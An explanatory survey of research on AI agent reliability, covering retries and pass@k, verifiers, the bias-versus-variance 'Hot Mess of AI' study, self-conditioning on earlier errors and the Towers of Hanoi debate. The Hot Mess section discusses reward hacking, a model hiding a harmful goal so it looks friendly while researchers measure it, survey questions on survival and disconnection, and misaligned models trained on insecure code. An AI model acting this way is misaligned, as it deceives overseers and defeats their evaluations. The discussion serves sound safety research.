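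Wording can also change the result. When the researchers rephrased the airline instructions without changing their meaning, GPT-5.2 kept only 87% of its accuracy, while GPT-5.5 lost none. An agent that fails every time a task is repeated word for word may therefore still succeed when the task is reworded.

In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the best of four runs scored higher than the average of the four in all 76 combinations of model, software and test. This is almost inevitable unless every run scores the same, so the size of the gap is more informative. In one combination, on a set of software repairs, the gap was 19.4 percentage points.

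### Which tasks retries would rescue

More attempts per task make it easier to tell unlucky failures from persistent ones. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In 25 of the tasks, the agent works with a simulated bank employee who can supply information, approve payments and change the instructions. The table shows the results for these tasks. The last two columns, calculated from Rupawalla's figures, show the share of tasks that a model passes at least once in two or eight attempts.

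| Model | One attempt | Tasks never passed | Passed 1–7 times | Passed all 8 times | Two attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 | 53% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 | 58% | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 | 57% | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 | 49% | 56% |

Sol does better than Grok on a single attempt, but Grok is ahead with one retry, and with eight attempts it passes 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, compared with Sol's 14. A retry could therefore rescue most of Grok's failures, although Grok never passed any task all eight times. Sol was far more predictable. It passed five tasks every time, never passed 11, and passed 63% of its attempts at the other nine. If Sol had had the same 42.5% chance on every task, it would probably have passed all 25 at least once.

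Someone choosing an agent to work alone would therefore prefer Sol to Grok, but someone who could run eight copies and recognise a correct result would prefer Grok. A safety test that reports only the average would wrongly rank Sol above Grok for the second user.

An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so eight failures do not prove that the task is impossible for it. The contrast between Sol and Grok also does not hold on every set of tasks. On the 25 tasks without the simulated employee, each model had five that it never passed.

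### The same wrong answer again

Pass counts cannot show whether an agent makes the same mistake each time, but Rupawalla also compared the payments. In one task, the agent must divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven. All 15 failures produced identical payments, which independent slips would not do. One partner received $165 too much, which is what happens if the agent leaves out a $275 sum owed to the business. Opus and Sol divided the money correctly in all 16 of their attempts, so switching to either model would have fixed the error, but asking Gemini and Grok to check each other would not.

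Other errors affected all four models. In 27 of 32 attempts to credit a customer for two returned payments, the models calculated the credits after deducting the fees and then charged the fees again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer was short by exactly $344.20. Retries could still have helped, because Opus completed the task correctly twice and Sol once. On a third task, all 32 attempts failed a check on how much the customer could still borrow to pay suppliers. In one failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent read the amount already borrowed but left it out of the calculation.

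The most consistent failure of this sort comes from *DMAIC-Bench*, where agents analyse data from factories. In 18 of its 97 tasks, a chart shows that the manufacturing process is unstable. The agent should then look for the cause instead of calculating how well the process meets its specifications, which is valid only for a stable process. Eight of the 13 agents failed all three attempts at all 18 tasks. The best agent passed four tasks at least once and two of them every time. In 216 of the 234 first attempts, the agent made the invalid calculation.

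Another 31 tasks require the agent to stop when an essential check fails. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent overall, passed ten of these on all three attempts and failed the other 21 every time, so retrying did not help. Agents often erred despite knowing that the check had failed. In 174 errors across both types of task, the agent's own record listed the correct result of the check before the analysis that this result ruled out.

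A failure that recurs on every retry may still be easy to fix. When the researchers added a paragraph saying that a justified early stop would count as completing the task, Astra's rate of correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%. It also became too cautious, and its rate of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. The paragraph did not help DeepSeek-v4-pro, and 12 of the 13 agents still made the right decision less than half the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Much of Astra's deficit was a habit of finishing the job, which an instruction could change. Most of the other agents had a more fundamental deficit or at least needed a different instruction.

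The scoring was also strict, because an invalid calculation counted as a failure even if the agent then disregarded the result. Experts reviewed 32 of these failures and found that 17 of the final reports relied on invalid evidence. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. Agents do tend to carry on, but this harms the final report perhaps half as often as the raw scores suggest.

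### How coverage grows with more attempts

Researchers often call pass@k, averaged over a set of tasks, an agent's coverage. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that an open model's coverage on a set of real software bugs rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. In several of their tests, the shortfall from full coverage shrank roughly as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower than exponential decline.

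This was puzzling, because the chance of failing *k* independent attempts at a single task is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers an explanation: *p* varies widely between tasks, and there is a long tail of very hard tasks. The agent soon solves the easy tasks, and further progress depends on tasks where each attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

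If every task has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, nine attempts leave only 0.2% of tasks unsolved. If the chances instead range evenly from 0 to 1, the average is still 50%, but the share of tasks left unsolved after *k* attempts is 1 / (*k* + 1), or 10% after nine. Halving that share takes about twice as many attempts. It takes even more when a larger share of tasks have almost no chance of success. For example, if the unsolved share falls as *k* to the power −0.3, halving it takes about ten times as many attempts.

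Recent agents show the same diminishing returns. In a study of 53,100 runs by Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of tasks on one attempt, 75.1% at least once in three attempts, and 48.8% all three times. These figures imply that it passed about 71% at least once in two attempts, so the second attempt added nearly nine percentage points and the third fewer than four. If every task had had the same 62.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would have passed 95% at least once in three. Averaged over all the models and the software they ran in, the share of tasks passed at least once rose from 44.4% after one attempt to 61.2% after three.

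Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, found even less benefit from repeated attempts. Their 3,000 tasks ask an agent to rebuild a scientific program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The model Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of the tasks in the first round and 27.9% at least once in three rounds. If it had had the same 22.8% chance on every task in each round, it would have solved about 54% at least once. The benefit may be somewhat larger than these results show, because Li, Shi and colleagues counted missing attempts as failures.

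Three attempts cannot distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who can make many more. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts.

### Finding the successful attempt

High coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An agent that solves a task once in 250 attempts also produces 249 wrong answers, and without a verifier the user has no good way to pick out the right one. Some tasks come with a verifier, such as a program's tests, but tests can miss errors. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a program by Qwen3.8-Max passed all six tests visible to the agent but crashed on a hidden input containing a previously unseen value.

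Even a good verifier becomes unreliable on hard tasks. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right on half of its attempts, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. That share falls to 50% if the agent is right on 5% of attempts, and to 16% if it is right on 1%. Running the agent until an answer passes does not improve these odds. Most of the later gains in coverage come from tasks with a low chance of success, where accepted answers are most likely to be wrong.

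Language models often do this checking, and they make mistakes too. In the study by Koc and colleagues, the model that marked the answers agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of individual criteria. When the researchers had it mark 40 complete answers repeatedly, six answers received both a pass and a fail. Even a model trained specifically to verify answers will accept some wrong ones.

Agents are not much better at judging their own work. The dashboard measures how often an agent is more confident about a successful run than about a failed one, and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 57% on the airline tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 72%. Choosing GPT-5.5's most confident attempt would therefore help, but it would be far from reliable.

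On the bank task with the double fees, Opus made the same wrong payment in five of its eight attempts and completed the task correctly in two. A majority vote would therefore have chosen the wrong payment. A clerk who knew that the customer should receive $14,942.09 would have rejected it.

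## Separating bias from variance: the "Hot Mess of AI" study

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is consistent across attempts and how much varies. Varying mistakes make an agent unreliable, but an agent that always makes the same mistake may be reliably doing the wrong thing. The work began in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Its larger question was whether very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

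### How the measure works

Statisticians split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues divide variance by total error and call the result error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and it approaches 1 if the answers scatter around the right one.

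The arithmetic is simplest for coding tasks, where an automatic test either passes or fails. If a test passes in a share *p* of an agent's runs, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Here are the averages for three invented agents:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
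| Always passes half the tests and always fails the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes every test 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Error-incoherence distinguishes the two agents that fail equally often, but it also depends on how often an agent fails. If an agent has the same chance of passing every test, its error-incoherence equals its pass rate. So when an agent's failures are pure chance, raising its pass rate from 50% to 90% also raises its error-incoherence from 50% to 90%.

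Because a test result is only pass or fail, an agent that fails in thirty different ways also counts as fully biased. Something similar happened in Lee's office and software tasks, where models that failed a task every time varied more from run to run in how closely they kept to the usual tools than models that succeeded every time.

### Errors scatter more in longer runs

The main experiments used models current in mid-2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science set, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The researchers showed the models ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers per question with each set, for a total of 30.

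For coding, agents tried to fix 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each agent attempted every problem 30 times, with a limit of one hour and 250 messages per attempt.

The researchers also asked the models survey questions about topics such as their own survival or changes to their goals, again collecting 30 answers to each. For multiple-choice questions, they measured error against the option labelled as safe. In an open-ended version, they converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured only how spread out these were. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example for its high variance.

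In all three settings, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took, with a few exceptions among the open-ended survey questions. The quirk in the measure is unlikely to explain the rise, because models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, and lower accuracy would tend to pull the measure down.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty might have caused both the longer attempts and their higher variance share. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy hardly differed between the halves, but the variance share was much higher in the longer half. Coding runs showed the same pattern when split by number of actions.

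Long reasoning does not seem to be harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning allowance, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Answers varied more when the allowance stayed the same and an attempt ran longer than usual for its question. Such attempts may run long because something has already gone wrong. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another possible reason, which is that a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify several. The variation would then come from the questions and not from the models.

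Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, predicts that the main cause is lost context, where an agent reads an important instruction early on but no longer acts on it thousands of tokens later. The post separates this from failing to look for information and from having the wrong values. It proposes two tests, repeating the instruction just before the critical decision and offering the agent a way to ask for more information. Failures that persisted in both tests would point to wrong values.

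Nobody has reported the results of these tests, and Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism. But if the prediction is right, a systematic deficit can cause high variance. An agent might regularly lose track of long tasks but forget something different each time, so its errors would vary between attempts.

### What averaging removes

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option, in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error were variance, averaging 32 answers would cut the total error by 48%. Only 3% of the remaining error would be variance, so averaging more answers would reduce it very little.

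As the researchers point out, this remedy, like a restart, is rarely available to agents whose actions change the world.

### Do larger models make more scattered errors?

The effect of model size is much more disputed. Hägele and colleagues grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by the length of Qwen3 32B's reasoning. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and on the easier questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest group, variance shrank more slowly than bias as models grew, so the remaining errors were more scattered. Errors on the hardest questions also became more scattered with size in Google's Gemma 3 family, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

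As a toy case, the researchers also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned from 20,000 recorded runs of the program, then generated their own runs of 2,048 steps each from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to suggest that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

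However, variance has a different meaning in this experiment. The networks always chose their most likely output, so retrying a walk from the same starting point would have led to the same place. The scatter must have come from the different starting points.

Sensitivity to wording, like GPT-5.2's on the airline tasks, can also make it hard to tell bias from variance. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) switched off random word choice in 13 models and reworded questions without changing their meaning. For up to 23% of questions, the rewording changed whether the model was right. A tester who repeated only the original wording would have counted any errors on those questions as bias.

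The idea that smarter systems are messier predates these experiments. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later co-authored the study, had five people rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others rank them by coherence. The smarter an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second.

RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results on size were mixed at best. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. RobertM thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three lines of evidence, the toy networks and the survey, showed a robust increase. But both are weak evidence about language models, because the toy networks have no randomness between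 attempts and the survey records the opinions of only eleven people. Sohl-Dickstein said the overall relationship with size was complex and relied more on the finding about length.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with error-incoherence. For multiple-choice answers, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that is right eight times out of nine on every question therefore gets the maximum score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets 0.125.

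This can make a model look less coherent just because it has improved. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five out of ten questions and is right 80% of the time on the other five. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and is right 90% of the time on the other nine. The large model departs from its usual answer slightly less often (9% of the time, compared with 10% for the small model), but its error-incoherence is 47%, while the small model's is 17%.

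Graham and colleagues then applied four common measures of consistency to the study's own data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, larger models were more consistent than the smallest ones on all four measures in all three families. The result was the same on GPQA. A larger share of a big model's remaining errors may still be scattered, but the model contradicts itself less often than a small one.

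### Industrial accidents or a steady wrong aim

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They argue that this makes it relatively more important to study goals that people specify badly in training, which can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Such goals would appear as bias, and they worry that this bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

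RobertM's main complaint was that scatter in answers is not what people usually mean by incoherence. One of the study's authors conceded in the discussion that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The authors also revised their blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for its sloppy parts.

The problem goes beyond the name, because varied behaviour can serve a fixed aim. As one commenter noted, in many games the best strategy is to choose moves at random with the right probabilities. An agent with a fixed harmful goal could also fail in different ways on different attempts because of random slips.

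A model that hides a harmful goal is a particularly difficult case. Sohl-Dickstein argued that it would fall under bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its trainers did not want. Another defender of the study argued that a highly capable model with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so scattered failures count against that possibility, but acknowledged that this evidence was "extremely weak", which seems fair. RobertM replied that a model hiding its goal would look friendly while researchers were measuring it. He and Sohl-Dickstein can both be right, since the bias will appear only if the test includes a situation in which the model acts on its goal.

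Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how much error there is. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it hardly ever errs. Sohl-Dickstein thought this would still be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the model has a bad goal of its own, but it doesn't address the case where a person gives the model a harmful task and can retry when it fails.

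### Tests on newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that had one clear reading and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so a model's position should stay the same each time it is asked. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers into positions that contradict each other.

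The models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each model kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Some of the scatter in earlier surveys may therefore have come from unclear questions, or from models having no preference. We can infer little about long tasks from this result, because the questions were short, the models used no tools, and most of the models that can reason at length had that ability switched off.

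Two other papers studied a different kind of consistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities that seven models gave for an event matched those implied by their other estimates. It separated the mismatches into random noise and a persistent part. The persistent part was largest for DeepSeek, at 44% of the variance, so noise made up more than half for every model.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether a model's preference for an option grew consistently as the option improved. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning passed 58.2% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the larger GPT-5.4 without reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that a larger reasoning allowance makes errors slightly more consistent. But the benefit varied by topic: reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Mini's pass rate by 28 percentage points on global politics and only 7 on personal freedom.

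Models deliberately trained to misbehave are much less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which other researchers use as a stand-in for AI with bad goals. It gave about 2.4 different positions per question, and when asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. It had also become worse at mathematics, but several other specially trained models were inconsistent without getting worse at it. In a small trial with two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their consistency.

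## A running-sum test: how an agent's own errors affect its next steps

Hägele and colleagues found that errors scatter more in longer runs, but did not establish why. One possible reason is that each mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names one or more of the words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two words is 57. Because the user provides the plan and the dictionary contains the knowledge needed, the test measures only execution, meaning how reliably the model carries out the steps.

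### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

If errors are independent and irreparable, a model with accuracy *p* per step completes *H* steps with probability *p* to the power *H*. Setting this to one half gives

*H* = ln(1/2) / ln *p* ≈ ln 2 / (1 − *p*)

The approximation holds when *p* is close to 1, because ln *p* is then close to −(1 − *p*). At 90% accuracy the model reaches about 6.6 steps, and one more percentage point adds less than a step. At 98% it reaches 34 steps, and at 99% it reaches 69.

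Progress that looks slow on short tests can therefore be fast on long tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step can double the length of task it completes by reaching 99.5%, and double it again by reaching 99.75%. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is why short tests can give a false impression of diminishing returns.

However, their own results show that the formula's assumptions fail. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and could not reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Larger models lasted longer, but even for Qwen3 32B, fewer than half the runs were free of errors after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

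The researchers also scored each turn separately, by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total. On this measure, an early mistake does not automatically make later turns wrong, but accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They had difficulty when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

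### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer or because the model sees its own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. They use the term "self-conditioning" for any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises.

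With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2) were almost perfect. With errors in the history, all the models became less accurate, and more errors lowered accuracy further. Greater size therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least over 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

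This result is stronger evidence than Lee's finding about unusual tool calls, because the researchers chose the earlier errors themselves. It also fits Razied's argument about the annotated chess game, because another wrong total is a likely continuation of a history full of wrong totals.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, because it rewards models for solving the task. Another possible explanation they give is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. Asking Gemma 3 to think step by step did not remove the effect, but that experiment was harder to control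 because the researchers had to invent the earlier reasoning as well as the answers.

Reasoning gives less protection when the history contains a whole mistaken argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models difficult problems, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

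| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy here and none on some other problem sets. But Qwen3-32B lost over 20 percentage points here, although reasoning had protected the Qwen3 family in the running-sum test. Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions in a number puzzle and found that the new attempts resembled the wrong one.

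The difference probably arises because a wrong total is just a number, which the model can ignore and recalculate, while a wrong solution gives it reasoning to follow. An agent's history usually contains plans and explanations, so it may be closer to the second case. Long histories can also weaken checking; *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made models reason more briefly and check their work less often.

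### A steeper fall than constant errors would give

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), Hou, Zhou and colleagues looked for the same departure from independence in three repetitive tasks. Models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long whole numbers, or multiply strings of Pauli matrices, which are symbols from quantum physics with a short multiplication table. They varied the length of the tasks and counted an answer as correct only if it was entirely right.

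In all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than it would with a constant error rate. With a 13-letter alphabet, GPT-5's accuracy fell to one half at about 167 letters, compared with 55 for Grok 4, 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4. If accuracy is one half at a given length, a constant error rate would leave 25% at twice that length, while a typical curve from Hou and colleagues' fits would leave about 2%.

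Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but these curves cannot show that. Each letter may be harder to get right in a longer string, whether or not the model has already made a mistake. Hou and colleagues did not plant any errors, and they do not commit to a mechanism. Their results therefore confirm that the error rate is not constant, but provide little evidence about self-conditioning.

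Their most useful experiment split the task into parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway length for Pauli strings rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, splitting would not have helped, because the chance of completing the whole task would still be the product of the chances for its parts. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when combining correct parts.

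Some errors look like independent slips. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that certain mistakes in carrying digits during addition fit a model in which each difficult carry has the same independent chance of error. It compared problems with the same number of difficult carries, so the error rate could still rise as problems get longer.

### One wrong number that never goes away

An error can also spoil a run without causing further errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3 8B, with reasoning switched off, on a ledger of 400 records sent one per message. For each record, the model had to count the records so far, copy a code, add two numbers and say whether the code had appeared before.

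The model's count was correct at all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Serval then raised one of the model's own counts by 10, at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval repeated the experiment but stated the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Here an old error stays in the record, whereas self-conditioning in the running-sum test creates new ones. Adding one to a wrong count is a correct step, and Sinha and colleagues would score it as correct. A remedy that prevents any second mistake would therefore still leave the final count wrong.

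Irrelevant text also caused errors. When Serval put a block of it before each message, the previously perfect count failed in all 20 runs. In a shorter, 200-step version, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the correct count appeared before every message. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again.

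The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although that comparison includes just five late errors. The rate rose partly because the task became harder. Codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier could only come up late in the run, and the model often missed them. A rising error rate is therefore weak evidence of self-conditioning unless the researchers also control what is in the history.

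### How newer models do

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and asked for a single total. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini about one in 540.

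Those models are from 2025. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models, including some from 2026, on counting identical items in a list. Claude Fable 5 could usually count up to 317 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. The median limit was 50, and none exceeded 627.

The models failed in two ways. Below its limit, a model made only a few isolated slips, but above it, accuracy collapsed. When Dai and Fan repeated the test around the limit, accuracy collapsed again at almost the same length. This collapse is a case of recurrence, which a restart does not fix. Reasoning did not help the typical model either. Across 77 models they tested with reasoning on and off, the median change was zero, even though reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens.

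Errors in counting identical items may be hard to fix by reasoning, because a written note helps only if the model can tell which item it refers to. In the running sum, the model can use each word to keep its place. A program could easily count identical items, but the model might not be able to copy them into the program correctly. Two models that had to copy the list into a tool began making mistakes after a few hundred items.

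In more complex work, the strongest recent models still do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model's own accuracy.

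### From sums to real work

Deleting old answers worked well in the running-sum test. When Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. Telling models to recheck earlier totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of space in their context windows, and Qwen3 models made new mistakes while checking. Majority voting at each turn helped very little, perhaps because all the votes were based on the same history of errors.

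The errors within a run of this test are therefore not independent. The dependence comes from the written record, so restarting with a clean history or editing the existing one removes it. This makes self-conditioning a weak protection against harm, because anyone who can restart an agent can eliminate it.

Editing the history is harder in real work. The running sum needs only the latest total and the dictionary, whereas an agent working on a software project may need to recall a decision it made hours earlier. One approach is to keep a short record of the current state and discard the rest. *SKILL.state* (2026) found that agents working this way did better than agents that kept their full history, on tests that included τ-bench. But an agent will inherit any wrong entry in the record, as Qwen3 inherited the wrong count. Errors can also spread to files and other parts of the agent's environment,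 so Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore the environment along with the history.

Some evidence suggests that real agents fail in similar ways. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic tests and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because they looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which an agent might also do because it has no better idea. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis projects, the largest group of long-horizon errors consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but relied on an earlier wrong result. These errors are more like Serval's wrong count than like self-conditioning.

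The running sum doesn't test deciding what to do, which is the most important part of many projects. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Claude judged that returning the agents to their state just before the first fault would have been enough to rescue 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Nobody reran the agents to check, and some might have chosen a better plan the second time.

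## The Towers of Hanoi puzzle: voting over a million steps

Majority voting barely helped in the running-sum test, perhaps because every vote was based on the same history, which already contained errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) generated each vote from a fresh context, and their system completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake.

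In the Towers of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must move to the spare peg, and afterwards they must move back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, and since one disk needs one move, M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

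### Apple's experiment and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made the puzzle a well-known test of language models. The Apple researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell to about zero at around eight or nine. It failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm and the model only had to carry it out. The researchers suggested that reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

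Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude with most of the writing. Some items in another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because the rules make it impossible for six or more pairs of people to cross in a boat that holds three. In the Towers of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though the trial was small.

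Apple's researchers dropped the impossible items in a revised version and noted that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also showed that length limits could not explain the wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and by Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the models had room to write out the moves for 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found no cut-off answers in a repeat of the puzzle with similar models.

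Goedecke argued in a blog post that supplying the algorithm could not help much because models already know it from their training data. Apple's researchers answered that supplying the algorithm did not help in Checkers Jumping either, which is a less familiar puzzle. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objected that the researchers had ignored mundane explanations in favour of a grand one. The critics seem right that the models understood the Towers of Hanoi, since the models could write a program to solve it. But in Apple's tests, they could not reliably write out a few hundred moves in one answer.

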